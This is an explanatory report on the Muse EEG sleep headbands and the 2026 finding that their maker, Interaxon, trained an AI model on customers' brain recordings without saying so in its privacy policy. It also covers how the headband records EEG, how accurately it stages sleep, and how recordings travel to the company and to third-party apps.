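# Muse sleep headbands and the use of customers' brain recordings to train AI

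## The Science report and the Muse users it concerns

In November 2026 the magazine *Science* reported that Interaxon, a Canadian company, had trained an AI model on about 50,000 hours of its customers' brain recordings and had not said so in its privacy policy. Interaxon amended the policy after *Science* questioned the company. The recordings came from Muse, a headband that Interaxon sells for meditation and sleep. Electrodes in the band pick up the brain's electrical activity through the skin, and Interaxon's software turns the signal into sounds during a session and charts afterwards.

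This account is based on published reports of the investigation and on Interaxon's own documents. In *Muse sleep band users weren’t told their brain data was training AI*, a detailed article for the security company Malwarebytes, Bradbury (2026) describes a year-long investigation that included a review of 57 companies that collect brain data. There seems to be little dispute about the central facts. According to 許 (2026), in the Chinese-language account *同意看睡眠報告不等於授權腦波 穿戴裝置蒐集數千萬小時隱私訓練AI*, Interaxon itself acknowledged using about 50,000 hours of recordings.

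Tom's Hardware's *Wearable sleep trackers are using your brainwaves to train AI models*, published on 9 November, credits the investigation to *Science* and the AI Accountability Network of the Pulitzer Center, a non-profit organisation that supports journalism. The network gives journalists money, training and help with data. The Pulitzer Center's project page, *The Global Harvesting of Brain Data*, places the investigation in a longer history of technology companies collecting personal information such as locations, contacts, heart rates and DNA. The Center's *New Cohort of Fellows Will Ask the 'Tough Questions' About AI* (2025) names eight fellows who would each spend ten months on an investigation. One is Jonathan Moens, a freelance science and investigative journalist in Italy working with *Science*. The announcement does not give his subject, but the magazine and the dates fit this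 investigation. The Open Society Foundations, Luminate, the Notre Dame-IBM Technology Ethics Lab and other donors fund the fellowships.

The report was out by 8 November 2026, the date of a social media post about it that appears in Tech Times UK's *Muse Users' Brain Data Was Used To Train AI* (2026).

### How much data, and whose

The "tens of millions of hours" of brain recordings in the Tom's Hardware headline about training AI is the combined total that several consumer companies hold, though a quick reader could easily take it for the amount that Muse users supplied. Interaxon's figure is 50,000 hours, which counts recordings used in training rather than recordings held.

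Interaxon does hold far more than 50,000 hours. In a June 2025 press release, Muse (the company trades under the name of its product) claimed a collection of over 1 billion minutes from more than 16 million sessions. That is about 16.7 million hours, or roughly an hour a session, which is plausible for a mix of short meditations and whole nights. If the claim is right, the 50,000 hours amount to about 0.3% of the collection. (The company's publicity also presents the whole billion minutes as the basis of its model, which is hard to square with the number in *Science*.)

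The number of people recorded is also unclear from the 50,000-hour total. At seven hours a night, the recordings would amount to about 7,000 nights, which could be one night from each of 7,000 customers or a year of nights from each of about twenty.

### The terms

Electroencephalography, or EEG, records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin of the head. When many nerve cells are active together, they produce small voltage changes that electrodes can measure from outside the skull. People often call the resulting traces "brainwaves". Neurologists use EEG to look for seizures, and sleep laboratories use it to tell sleep stages apart. A Muse headband also records EEG, but it has fewer electrodes than a clinical system, as Tech Times UK points out, and this limits how far findings about hospital EEG apply to it.

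A brain foundation model is a large AI model that learns general patterns from many people's brain recordings and that developers then adapt to particular tasks. The term is also used for language models, which are trained in the same two stages. The NIH BRAIN Initiative's *BRAIN Neuroethics Working Group (NEWG) Meeting* (2026) summarises a January 2026 meeting where the Yale biomedical engineer Shreya Saxena listed decoding behaviour, detecting disease and predicting clinical outcomes among the tasks for brain models. Another speaker, Josue Ortega Caro, presented a brain foundation model called BrainLM, which learned from nearly 80,000 brain scans (about 6,700 hours) from two large research collections, UK Biobank and the Human Connectome Project. The scans are functional MRI, which tracks brain activity through blood flow, so their hours are not directly comparable with hours of EEG. 許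 cites an EEG example from the start-up Piramidal, which worked with the Cleveland Clinic and used more than 4 million hours of recordings to build a seizure detector. In preliminary research, the detector caught 90% of seizures.

These results explain why a company would want such a model, but they are not evidence about Interaxon's model. Tech Times UK notes that the investigation did not establish that the Muse model can detect seizures.

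The origin of the data matters as much as the amount. Hanley, Yeh and colleagues (2026) observe in *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* that researchers and clinicians have historically collected brain data in tightly governed settings. Hospitals and universities that record EEGs normally work under rules about consent and later use. The Muse recordings came from people who had bought a headband and been given a consumer privacy policy.

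De-identified data is data stripped of direct identifiers such as names and email addresses. Bradbury reports that Interaxon removed these before training. Anonymous data meets a stricter standard, which is that nobody can reasonably link it to a person any longer. A recording can be de-identified without being anonymous, because deleting the name attached to a file doesn't change the recording itself.

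Under opt-in, a company uses the data only after the user agrees, while under opt-out it uses the data until the user objects. Emotiv, another maker of EEG headsets, moved to opt-in for AI training after the investigation, according to 許. Both arrangements depend on the user knowing about the training. Interaxon's policy did not explicitly mention it before the change, so a customer who read the policy would have found nothing to accept or refuse.

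### Interaxon and its headbands

Interaxon was founded in 2007 and is based in Toronto. In Muse's *Our story*, the co-founders Ariel Garten and Chris Aimone describe their aim as taking brain measurement out of the laboratory and into everyday use. In an early demonstration at the 2010 Winter Olympics, visitors could control the lighting on the CN Tower, Niagara Falls and the Parliament buildings, in the company's words, "with their minds".

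The first Muse headband followed in 2014. It was a meditation aid that measured EEG and gave wearers feedback on their mental state while they meditated. In 2017 the company and the eyewear brand Smith showed a pair of EEG sunglasses. In 2018 the Muse 2 added a PPG sensor, which uses light to measure the pulse.

Muse moved into sleep in 2019 with the Muse S, a headband comfortable enough to wear in bed. Each customer could now supply much more data, since a night lasts many times longer than a typical meditation. A second version in 2022 added a feature that detects when the wearer has woken and tries to guide them back to sleep. The current model, the Muse S Athena, went on sale in March 2025 and adds fNIRS, a second light-based sensor, which measures blood oxygen in the outer layer of the brain.

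Interaxon was interested in applying AI to its collection before the Athena. A press release that Business Wire carried in January 2021 described work by a researcher named Banville on self-supervised learning, in which a model learns from recordings that no expert has labelled. Banville tested the method on identifying sleep stages in overnight recordings and on detecting abnormal EEG. When labelled examples were scarce, it outperformed the conventional approach of learning from labels alone. The release named researchers at Interaxon, with "one of the largest brain data (EEG) collections in the world", among those who stood to benefit. Labelling a night of sleep takes an expert's time, and Interaxon had a great many nights that no expert had looked at. A method of this kind made those nights useful for training.

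The criticism in *Science* concerns the privacy policy, which is where customers would look to find out what happens to their data. By June 2025 Interaxon was announcing its "Foundational Brain Model" to the press and comparing it to ChatGPT, so anyone who followed its press releases could have learned that it was training AI on Muse sessions. But customers do not generally read press releases for this purpose, and a company cannot reasonably expect them to.

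### The people who wear one

Interaxon claims more than 500,000 "members" in all. It does not define the word on the page where the number appears, so the figure could be the number of accounts ever created or the number of people who currently use the headband.

Many of these users want help with sleep. In Muse's October 2025 press release, *Sleep, by Design*, chief marketing officer Nadia Kumentas put the share at nearly half of Muse S customers. The usual thorough measurement of sleep is polysomnography, an overnight recording, often in a laboratory, that combines EEG with sensors for breathing, movement and heart rate. Muse advertises the headband as "A Sleep Lab at Home", and researchers use it in a similar role. Sunnybrook, a Toronto hospital, sent study participants home with the band for three nights. According to the hospital's *MUSE Headband Instruction Card*, the band measures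 their sleep stages, sleep quality and heart rate.

Ordinary customers get their results as charts. The examples on Muse's sleep page show hours of sleep, sleep stages, a score for the intensity of deep sleep, interruptions, and the share of the night spent lying on one side. People who sleep badly often have little idea of what happened during the night, and the charts give them a record of it in the morning.

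The band is also designed to change the sleep it measures. *All the World's Neural Data, No Common Rule* (2026), an article by Davis Wright Tremaine, a US law firm that tracks the industry, makes this point about Muse and about EEG earbuds that NextSense launched in February 2026. Interaxon's October 2025 release describes one feature that plays audio to help the wearer fall asleep. Another, scheduled for December 2025, plays very quiet sounds such as pink noise during deep sleep, timed to the wearer's EEG, and pauses if the brain shows signs of disturbance. Interaxon, which sells the band, says these sounds strengthen the slow-wave sleep most important to memory and recovery. The company also planned an alarm that waits for a light point in the last sleep cycle, and an "AI Coach" that explains the data in plain language. It states that Muse is a general wellness product and not a medical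 device, although its chief executive, Jean-Michel Fournier, called it "a clinical-grade platform" in the June 2025 release.

All of these features require Interaxon's software to analyse the wearer's EEG, so anyone who buys the band for sleep has accepted that analysis. Training a model is a further use of the same recording, and 許 reports experts' view that agreeing to a sleep tracker's health report does not amount to donating one's brainwaves to AI training. In its October release, however, Interaxon presents the model as powering the coach, the sound cues and the alarm. If so, the customers whose recordings trained the model get some of the benefit back. But in June the company had also promoted its technology for pharmaceutical companies, researchers and health technology firms, which someone who bought a headband to sleep better would have had no particular reason to expect.

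## What the headband records during a night's sleep

A Muse headband records small voltages on the forehead and behind the ears, along with the wearer's pulse and movements. The app calculates its sleep charts from these measurements.

### Where the signal comes from

Nerve cells produce two main kinds of electrical event, and EEG mostly detects the weaker one, the postsynaptic potential. This is the voltage change in a cell that receives a signal, and it reaches only 0.1 to 10 millivolts but lasts 10 to 20 milliseconds. An action potential, the spike a cell sends along its own fibre, reaches 70 to 110 millivolts but lasts only about 0.3 milliseconds. According to *Review on solving the forward problem in EEG source analysis*, neighbouring cells are unlikely to fire at the same instant, whereas the slower postsynaptic potentials overlap and add up.

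The pyramidal cells of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, are parallel to one another and at right angles to the surface, so their electric fields add together. If the cells pointed in random directions, the fields would mostly cancel. According to *Concurrent fNIRS and EEG for Brain Function Investigation*, a recorded signal comes from tens of thousands of synchronised cells.

*Characterizing and Modulating Brain Circuitry through Transcranial Magnetic Stimulation Combined with Electroencephalography* describes the layers between these cells and an electrode: brain tissue, blood, the fluid around the brain, a tough membrane called the dura, the skull and the skin. The skull conducts poorly and the tissues spread the current sideways, so millivolts at the cells become microvolts, or millionths of a volt, at the skin. The simulator in Hauptmann's *muse-rs* (2026), a software library for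 reading Muse headbands, imitates an EEG with peaks of about 40 microvolts. An AA battery supplies 1.5 volts, nearly 40,000 times as much.

The spreading also blurs the signal. *Spatiotemporal patterns of spontaneous brain activity* puts the spatial resolution of EEG at 10 to 20 millimetres even with many electrodes, and only for activity near the surface of the cortex. EEG is much better at timing, since it can follow changes over a few milliseconds.

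### Rhythms and sleep stages

Researchers describe an EEG by how fast the voltage rises and falls, in cycles per second, or hertz (Hz). *Morning Appointment Time Rather Than Training Load Affects Sleep*, a study of young rugby players who slept in a similar headband called the Dreem 3, divides these frequencies into bands called delta (0.5 to 4 Hz), theta (4 to 8 Hz), alpha (8 to 14 Hz) and beta (15 to 30 Hz). Anything faster is usually called gamma. The exact boundaries are conventions and differ a little between studies. A real trace contains several of these rhythms at once, and software separates them by calculating the signal's power at each frequency.

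Sleep staging divides the night into 30-second epochs and labels each one by its dominant pattern. Markov, Elgendi and Menon (2025), in *Evaluating the performance of wearable EEG sleep monitoring devices*, summarise the American Academy of Sleep Medicine's rules, which are the most widely used. The alpha rhythm marks relaxed wakefulness. Theta waves take over as a person drifts off, in a brief transition called stage N1. Stage N2 has K-complexes, which are single large waves, and sleep spindles, which are short bursts at roughly 11 to 16 Hz. Stage N3, or deep sleep, has large, slow delta waves.

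The remaining stage is REM sleep, named after its rapid eye movements and known for vivid dreams. Its EEG is a low-voltage mixture of frequencies that can look much like light sleep, so a sleep laboratory also records eye movements and the chin muscles, which go slack in REM. Most of the wearable devices that Markov and colleagues reviewed had no eye or muscle channels, so people who scored those recordings by hand had to recognise REM from the EEG alone.

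In the studies that Markov and colleagues pooled, N2 took up 41% of the epochs on average, wakefulness 18%, deep sleep and REM 17% each, and N1 7%.

### What four electrodes can pick up

Because a voltage is a difference between two points, Muse measures each electrode against a reference in the middle of the forehead. The stream of readings from one electrode is called a channel. The headband has four channels, two from the left and right of the forehead (AF7 and AF8 on the standard map of the head) and two from behind the ears (TP9 and TP10). Muse's *The Brain Sensing Headband Tech Spec Sheet*, which describes the first model, lists seven sensors for these four channels. The other three sensors provide the reference and help suppress electrical noise.

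The forehead electrodes are only a few centimetres from the reference, and any activity that reaches an electrode and the reference equally cancels out. The channels behind the ears span more of the head. Each of the four channels is measured against the reference, so a disturbance there can show up in all of them.

*Smart Wearable EEG Devices* (Kosnacova, Horvath and colleagues, 2026) describes clinical headsets with 19 to 21 electrodes and research caps with 32. That many electrodes let a specialist see roughly where unusual activity begins and how it spreads, which matters when looking for seizures. Headbands sacrifice most of this coverage, especially at the back of the head, for comfort.

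Sleep staging needs few EEG channels. Lanthier, Foti and colleagues (2025) compared the Muse S with full polysomnography in *Assessing the performance of a portable electroencephalographic sleep monitor*. Their laboratory set-up had at least three EEG channels, covering the front, top and back of the head, plus two channels for the eyes, two for the chin, four for the legs and two for the heart. A sleep laboratory therefore differs from Muse mainly in where it places the electrodes and what else it measures.

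Muse has no electrodes at the back of the head, where the alpha rhythm is strongest. This rhythm normally rises when a resting person closes their eyes. Mikhaylov, Saeed and colleagues (2024), in *Comparison of EEG Signal Spectral Characteristics Obtained with Consumer- and Research-Grade Devices*, recorded 19 healthy volunteers with their eyes open and closed. A rival headband with electrodes at the back of the head captured the rise clearly, but Muse's forehead channels did not. The fading of alpha is one of the main signs of falling asleep, so Muse records less evidence of when sleep begins.

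The headband records the larger events of sleep. Lanthier and colleagues compared Muse traces with simultaneous laboratory traces and saw the same K-complexes, spindles and slow waves in both. They also saw rapid eye movements, which Muse can detect without a dedicated eye channel because its forehead electrodes are close to the eyes.

### Noise

Those eye movements contaminate the recording for anyone interested only in the brain. An eyeball has a small voltage between its front and back, so turning it changes the voltage on the nearby skin, as does blinking. The effect falls mostly in the slow delta and theta bands, so it can look like slow brain activity. Mikhaylov and colleagues suggest that a reference electrode in the middle of the forehead makes a recording especially prone to this contamination.

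Muscles also produce voltages, often at higher frequencies than the brain rhythms used to identify sleep stages. The specification sheet for the first Muse listed measures of muscle activity, blinks and jaw clenches for developers, all taken from the same electrodes as the EEG. Muse's recordings can therefore contain signs of jaw clenching as well as brain activity during sleep.

Poor contact is a more basic problem. Laboratory electrodes usually have gel or paste under them, while Muse's are dry and rely on the band to press them against the skin. When a sleeper turns over, an electrode can shift or lift, causing a jump in voltage that may be many times larger than the EEG. Hauptmann's viewing program starts at a scale of ±500 microvolts for a real headband, to leave room for typical disturbances on first connection, and ±50 microvolts for the simulator, which has no such disturbances.

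Mikhaylov and colleagues had particular trouble with the electrodes behind the ears, TP9 and TP10. In 17 recordings, most of those made with the Muse S, the signal from these electrodes did not look like EEG at all, although the indicators in the Muse software were green. The forehead signal was usable, but it had more power than the research amplifier's in every frequency band and matched it poorly. Part of that mismatch was to be expected, because the researchers recorded with one device after another and the research electrodes were in slightly different places. Those differences would not account for the unusable channels, whose cause remained unknown.

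*Comparison of Medical and Consumer Wireless EEG Systems* (2017) found that a Muse of that period also varied more between repeat recordings than three other devices. With eyes closed, the power in its two recordings differed by a ratio of 1.125 to 1.225, while the other devices' recordings matched to within 2.5%.

All of these volunteers were awake. A sleeping person blinks less and produces larger slow waves, which should make sleep stages easier to identify than the waking results suggest. But nobody adjusts the band during the night. In the overnight study by Lanthier and colleagues, 9 of 56 recordings (16%) were too poor to use. They also noticed that quality fell when electrodes made poor contact or when a headband had worn out after 14 to 20 nights of use. Dampening the electrodes with a cloth sometimes helped.

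### The other sensors

EEG makes up only part of a night's data, and the rest depends on the model.

| Model | EEG | Other sensors |
|---|---|---|
| Muse (2014) | 4 channels | Accelerometer |
| Muse 2 (2018) | 4 channels, 12-bit | PPG, accelerometer, gyroscope |
| Muse S, earlier versions (from 2019) | 4 channels, 12-bit | PPG, accelerometer, gyroscope |
| Muse S Athena (2025) | 4 channels, 14-bit | PPG, fNIRS, accelerometer, gyroscope |

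The PPG sensor detects the pulse from slight changes in the light that the skin reflects. The accelerometer measures movement and the direction of gravity, and the gyroscope measures turning. Together, these two motion sensors can detect a sleeper rolling over and the small, regular movements of breathing. Hauptmann gives their rate as about 52 readings a second, compared with 64 for the optical sensors.

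The fNIRS sensor on the Athena tracks blood oxygen using near-infrared light, which blood absorbs differently depending on how much oxygen it carries. Muse mainly promotes the sensor for daytime training. In one exercise, the user keeps an owl flying on the screen through mental effort, and the owl slows down when the effort drops. Blood oxygen changes over seconds, much more slowly than the electrical activity that defines a spindle or a K-complex, so fNIRS cannot replace EEG in sleep staging.

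The "bits" in the table describe how finely the headband measures voltage. A 12-bit reading can take 4,096 different values and a 14-bit reading 16,384. In Hauptmann's documentation, one step is about 0.49 microvolts on the older models and 0.09 on the Athena. That is a real improvement on paper, though its value depends on the noise. The first Muse had about 2 microvolts of noise, which would swamp steps this small, and Muse says that a new amplifier has reduced noise on the Athena. (Kosnacova and colleagues list the Athena's EEG as 20-bit with seven channels. These numbers probably come from its PPG resolution and its count of sensors, since Muse and Hauptmann both give 14 bits and four standard channels.)

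The Athena can also take four auxiliary electrodes, and the previous Muse S can take two. A researcher might put these on the chin or the back of the head, but an ordinary customer would not normally use them while sleeping in the band.

### The size of a night

Lanthier and colleagues recorded with the Muse S at 256 readings a second on each channel. Hauptmann gives the same rate for the older headbands and the Athena, and *Muse 2 Headband Specifications*, a university information sheet, gives it for the Muse 2. The first Muse had a selectable rate of 220 to 500 readings a second.

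A sampling rate of 256 Hz is more than enough for sleep staging. A digital recording can represent frequencies up to half its sampling rate, here 128 Hz, and the rhythms used in staging lie below about 30 Hz.

Over eight hours, the EEG alone produces about 29.5 million readings (4 channels × 256 readings per second × 28,800 seconds = 29,491,200). At 14 bits each, they would take up about 52 megabytes uncompressed, roughly as much as a dozen phone photographs.

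The motion sensors add about 9 million readings (three directions each for the accelerometer and the gyroscope). The optical sensors could add between 7 million and 29 million, depending on whether the Athena runs in the 4-, 8- or 16-channel mode that Hauptmann documents. The 16-channel mode would produce the same number of optical readings as EEG readings. These figures are for what the hardware can produce, and the Muse app may not keep every reading.

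### From voltages to a sleep report

The headband does little of the analysis. For the first Muse, the company kept only basic filtering and compression on the band and moved the rest of the processing to the phone or computer, to save battery and gain processing power.

The software has to identify which parts of the signal are usable. In the study by Lanthier and colleagues, Interaxon's algorithms assessed the quality of every channel and then classified the night's sleep into stages. They divided each recording into the standard 30-second epochs, starting when the lights went off. An eight-hour night has 960 epochs, each containing 30,720 EEG readings.

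The rugby study describes how the Dreem 3 then labels each epoch. The headband's software calculates the relative power in the delta, theta, alpha and beta bands, and a classifier uses these values to label the epoch as wakefulness, light sleep, deep sleep or REM. An epoch with a lot of delta power, for instance, would probably be labelled deep sleep. The sequence of labels forms a hypnogram, the stepped chart of sleep stages across the night.

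According to Muse's *Revolutionizing sleep monitoring*, two sleep technologists labelled every epoch in 200 overnight Muse S recordings from 147 people. Interaxon's researchers used 126 of the recordings to train the company's sleep classifier, 33 to tune it and 41 to test it. On the test recordings, the classifier gave the same label as the technologists in 86% of epochs. This is a good result, but the technologists were looking at Muse data, so the test could not measure whether they would have chosen different labels with a full set of laboratory sensors.

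The researchers then applied the algorithm to 1,020 recordings. Older people had less deep sleep, less REM sleep and more N2 sleep, consistent with earlier sleep research.

The summary figures are simple arithmetic on the night's 960 labels, which are themselves derived from about 29.5 million voltages. Total sleep time is the number of sleep epochs multiplied by half a minute. The time taken to fall asleep runs from lights out to the first sleep epoch, and sleep efficiency is the percentage of time in bed spent asleep. The app merges N1 and N2 into "light" sleep. An example that Muse publishes shows a score of 76, 7 hours 33 minutes asleep, and a chart of the night in four stages: awake, REM, light and deep.

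Nobody can play back a night's EEG and hear the sleeper's inner speech or watch a dream, because each reading sums the signals of tens of thousands of cells or more, blurred by the skull and taken at only four places on the head. Muse's Dream Recall feature detects REM sleep, a stage in which people often dream, and gently wakes the user in the hope that they will remember the dream, because the headband cannot detect what they are dreaming about. The recording may still hold clues to a person's health or identity.

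### How accurate the staging is

Lanthier and colleagues ran the most direct test of Muse's sleep staging. Fifty-six adults spent one night in a sleep laboratory in Ottawa, wearing both a Muse S and full polysomnography equipment. A technologist scored the laboratory recordings without seeing Muse's results. Interaxon's algorithm scored the Muse recordings, and the only laboratory data the company saw were the times the lights went off and on.

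Rébecca Robillard, one of the researchers, held an Emerging Research Innovators in Mental Health award that funded the study. Interaxon supplied headbands but no funding. Its software scored the Muse data, but the company had no obvious way to influence the comparison.

Without the nine poor recordings, 47 people remained. They were 20 to 71 years old, with an average age of about 32, and 53% were women. The researchers had not selected for good sleepers, and 80% scored above the usual cut-off for poor sleep on a questionnaire. Eight had a sleep-related breathing disorder.

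The headline result was a Cohen's kappa of 0.76. Kappa measures how far two sets of labels agree beyond what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Kappa corrects for chance because N2 is so common that two scorers could agree on many epochs by guessing it often. If chance agreement were 0.30, a kappa of 0.76 would mean an observed agreement of 0.30 + 0.76 × 0.70, or about 83%. Muse and the technologist would then have given different labels to the other 17%, or about 80 minutes of an eight-hour night. The assumption of 0.30 is reasonable because chance agreement would be about 0.26 if both scorers used the stages in the average proportions that Markov and colleagues report.

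Agreement varied a good deal by sleep stage. The table compares the results for Muse with the average for wearable EEG devices and with agreement between human scorers. The figures for human scorers come from a meta-analysis cited in *ZleepAnlystNet*, a paper on another staging algorithm.

| Kappa | Muse S (Lanthier and colleagues) | Wearable EEG average (Markov and colleagues) | Human scorers (*ZleepAnlystNet*) |
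|---|---|---|---|
| All stages | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Wake | 0.84 | 0.75 | 0.70 |
| N1 | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.24 |
| N2 | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.57 |
| N3 (deep) | 0.77 | 0.76 | 0.57 |
| REM | 0.85 | 0.74 | 0.69 |

Muse did better than the average wearable on every stage, though the difference for deep sleep was negligible. All the devices did worst on N1. Its faint, mixed brain activity overlaps with both wakefulness and N2, and human experts disagree about it more than about any other stage.

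Muse advertises the result as "88-96%" agreement with polysomnography. These percentages are easy to misread because each is the accuracy for a single stage, and it counts as correct every epoch that both scorers agreed was not that stage. REM takes up about 17% of a typical night, so a headband that never reported REM would still be about 83% accurate for REM.

Lanthier and colleagues report accuracies of 96.4% for wakefulness, 87.7% for light sleep (N1 and N2 combined), 93.8% for deep sleep and 96.0% for REM. Each mislabelled epoch counts as an error for two stages, the one it belonged to and the one it received. Halving the sum of the four error rates corrects for this and shows that about 13% of epochs were mislabelled. Muse's labels therefore matched the technologist's on roughly 87% of epochs, which leaves about an hour of disagreement in an eight-hour night. Agreement on 87% of epochs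 is the fairest single figure for a customer, because the app reports these same four stages.

Many of the errors cancel out in the nightly totals. Muse overestimated total sleep by 6.7 minutes on average, and on 94% of nights it was within half an hour of the laboratory's figure. Its deep sleep estimates were less reliable, averaging 75.0 minutes against the laboratory's 59.8, an overestimate of about a quarter. The spread in the results implies that most nights' deep sleep estimates would fall between 25 minutes too low and 56 minutes too high. Someone who compares their deep sleep with a published norm could easily draw the wrong conclusion, although a consistent bias would matter less when comparing their own nights.

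Muse's estimates of sleep efficiency and the time taken to fall asleep were also less accurate for people who took longer to fall asleep or spent more of the night awake. Muse labelled about a fifth of waking epochs as sleep, so its report may overstate how long a person slept if they lay still but awake for an hour, as many people with insomnia do. Muse was about as accurate for the eight participants with a breathing disorder as for the rest, with a kappa of 0.74, but this is a very small group.

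Muse also says its kappa makes the headband "as reliable as two human sleep technologists". The comparison holds for the overall average of 0.76 in the meta-analysis. However, human agreement varies greatly from place to place, so Muse compares well with some groups of scorers and poorly with others. In one dataset in *Scoring sleep with artificial intelligence enables quantification of sleep stage ambiguity*, individual experts reached only 0.62 with each other, while automatic scoring of the same recordings reached 0.69. Three scorers in *Analysis of Interrater Reliability and Interpretive Discrepancies in Polysomnography Scoring* reached 0.93.

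In the table's human column, the overall kappa and the kappas for the separate stages presumably come from different sets of studies. An overall kappa is a weighted average of the stage kappas, so it cannot be 0.76 when every stage value from the same data is 0.70 or lower. The table therefore does not show that Muse identifies deep sleep better than a trained person does, especially as only one technologist scored the laboratory recordings. Without a second scorer, nobody can tell how many of the disagreements were Muse's mistakes and how many were the technologist's.

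Conditions at home are also harder than in the study, where technicians fitted the headbands. A customer who puts the band on loosely, or has already worn it for a month, may get a poorer signal. Muse cites the study in its advertising for the Athena, but Lanthier and colleagues describe a Muse S with two auxiliary channels and no fNIRS, which matches the previous model. The study did not test the Athena, which has different electrodes and a new amplifier and may well do better.

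## How a recording travels from the headband to the company

A Muse headband sends its recording to a phone by Bluetooth, and the phone sends it to Interaxon's servers over the internet. The user gets a report in the app. Interaxon's collection includes the full EEG from whole nights, which anyone with the right software could use to work out the sleep stages again. The company was collecting customers' recordings for research by 2014, about eleven years before it announced its AI model.

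### From the headband to the phone

The headband sends out its readings continuously while the user wears it. A tutorial used in a course at Aalto University in Finland shows how to view them on a computer with a program called MuseLab. The readings start to arrive within seconds, and a student can plot the raw EEG live. Interaxon's own app needs the same live signal because the sounds it plays during a session respond to the wearer's brain activity.

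When the Bluetooth connection is weak, packets of data go missing and leave gaps in the recording. In *Do try this at home*, Banville, Abou Jaoude and colleagues (2024) filled such gaps in Muse customers' recordings by drawing a straight line between the readings on either side.

### Accounts and offline use

Muse's set-up guide tells new owners to download the app and create an account. Owners therefore normally start with an account, though this instruction doesn't prove that the app requires one to record.

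The app seems able to record without an internet connection. The American Psychiatric Association reviewed it in December 2019 as an example of how to assess a health app, and found that it worked offline with the headband. But the app could still upload the session once the phone reconnects, so switching on flight mode at bedtime may only delay the transfer until morning.

The APA reviewers found that the app stored data online, but they could not tell whether it also kept a copy on the phone. They also noted that the app shared data with many third parties, which it listed. In *Offline Usability*, a post on a user forum, a Muse S owner called JD wrote that the Muse app would not open session data without a connection. If that is right, the app fetches at least part of a user's history from Interaxon's servers. Neither source is strong evidence, because the review is seven years old and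 the post describes one person's experience.

Apple requires developers to declare what data their apps collect. A 2024 version of the App Store's *Muse* page lists the types that Interaxon may link to a user's identity: purchases, location, contact information, user content, identifiers, usage data, diagnostics and "other data". The list does not mention brain recordings or include Apple's separate category for health and fitness, so the EEG presumably comes under user content or other data.

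### What Interaxon stores

The clearest evidence that Interaxon stores raw EEG comes from research involving its own staff. Banville and colleagues took 1,020 nights, each from a different person and averaging 7.6 hours, from the company's database of Muse users. They cut the recordings into 30-second windows, discarded any window in which the voltage swung by more than 250 microvolts, and measured how the four channels varied together in nine frequency bands. A sleep score or a chart of sleep stages would not be enough for this analysis, so the voltage readings themselves must have reached the company. An eight-hour night of readings takes up roughly 52 megabytes, which is small enough to send over an ordinary home connection.

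This does not show that Interaxon keeps every night's recording. The researchers chose recordings of 5 to 11 hours with excellent signal quality, and the company may treat short or noisy sessions differently.

Each recording came with the user's age and sex, the date, and the continent where the user made it. Users entered their ages in their profiles, so a few may be false. The researchers had no information about users' medical conditions.

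The database also links recordings from the same person. Banville and colleagues could tell that 138 people appeared in both their meditation and sleep datasets. They also followed eight frequent users over periods of 153 to 529 days. Four of these users together supplied 539 nights of EEG, or more than 4,100 hours. The researchers call the database anonymised, which presumably means they saw no names or email addresses, but the company must have some lasting identifier that ties a person's sessions together. The researchers took some care with these long series, showing only 50 recordings from each person in their published graphs and shifting the dates by random amounts.

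One of the series covers 529 days, so Interaxon must have kept the first session in that series in its database for at least that long. It could keep recordings for much longer, but Banville and colleagues do not give a retention period, a deletion procedure or the location of the servers.

Bradbury advises customers to check the privacy policy and ask about opting out and deletion. Some also have a legal right to see or erase their data, depending on where they live. Bradbury points out that removing a recording's influence from a model already trained on it is extremely difficult, so a request is more effective before training. Deleting the stored file afterward would still keep it out of later training.

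### What the user gets back

The user gets a page of charts in return for the recording. Muse's guide to the sleep headband presents these charts as a way to follow one's sleep over time, and they are probably enough for that. They are much less useful for checking the company's analysis or taking the recording elsewhere.

One customer wrote in an App Store review that the app had sent sleep data to Apple Health for a few days and then stopped, around the time of a software update. The reviewer could find no other way to export anything meaningful. The app's charts marked only the hours, so the reviewer could not match an awakening with a change in heart rate. Judging by the review's title, the Apple Health transfer later started working again, and Interaxon may have added other export options since. Even a working transfer would not normally include the EEG.

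### Apps and clinics that record from the headband

Owners who want the raw signal can use Mind Monitor, a third-party app published by the developer James Clutterbuck. It connects directly to the headband and is meant to report only raw data. According to a reply in JD's forum thread, the app saves a recording as a CSV file, a plain table that any spreadsheet program can open. Android users then choose where to send the file. On an iPhone, new installations upload recordings to the user's iCloud Drive by default, according to a 2026 version of the app's App Store page. Those recordings are still stored on a company's servers, but in the user's own account.

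The headband connects to only one app at a time, so an owner who records a night with Mind Monitor misses Muse's sleep report for that night. Mind Monitor's developer says this limit is a common cause of connection trouble, because Interaxon's app may connect first. A recording made with Mind Monitor presumably doesn't reach Interaxon, which makes the app one of the few practical ways to use the headband without adding to the company's collection of recordings.

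Researchers use the same route. In *Self-Awareness of Goals Task (SAGT) and Planning Skills*, a study of decision-making, a Muse 2 sent its readings to a phone running Mind Monitor, which also calculated the power in each frequency band. Another app, Opti Brain, lets users save and name their recordings and turn them into maps and films of brain activity. Its App Store page lists the Athena as a supported headband.

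Clinics also use the headband. Myndlift sells neurofeedback, in which people practise changing their brain activity while they get live information about it. The company runs an at-home programme under the name Dr. Trish Leigh & Co. Under the programme's *Terms of Service*, the client receives a Muse headband by post but uses Myndlift's own app, which records the EEG and data on behaviour. A practitioner runs the sessions and keeps in touch by video, phone or email. Children under 13 may use the app only through a practitioner.

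A client of this programme has to consider how Myndlift and the practitioner handle the recordings, as well as how Interaxon does. Under the terms, Interaxon is a supplier, and Myndlift accepts no responsibility for any Interaxon software that comes with the headband. If Myndlift merges or is bought, it can transfer its agreement with the client after notifying them, without asking for consent.

### Research on customers' recordings

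Interaxon and McMaster University, in Hamilton, Ontario, published a large study of Muse users long before the company had a brain foundation model. *Characterizing Population EEG Dynamics throughout Adulthood* (Hashemi, Pino et al., *eNeuro*, 2016) used recordings that 6,029 people made between May 2014 and January 2015. Interaxon co-founder Chris Aimone was a co-author.

The users were 18 to 88 years old, and about 73% were men. For the first minute of each session, they closed their eyes and thought of as many examples as they could of three categories, one after another. They then counted their breaths for 3 to 20 minutes. The app needed the first minute to set a baseline for its feedback, and the researchers also used it as a sample of a busy mind to compare with a calmer one.

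Home recordings were very noisy, and the researchers rejected 47% of the 139,548 sessions originally in the database. They then kept at most five sessions from each person so that a few frequent users would not dominate the results. This left 22,386 sessions.

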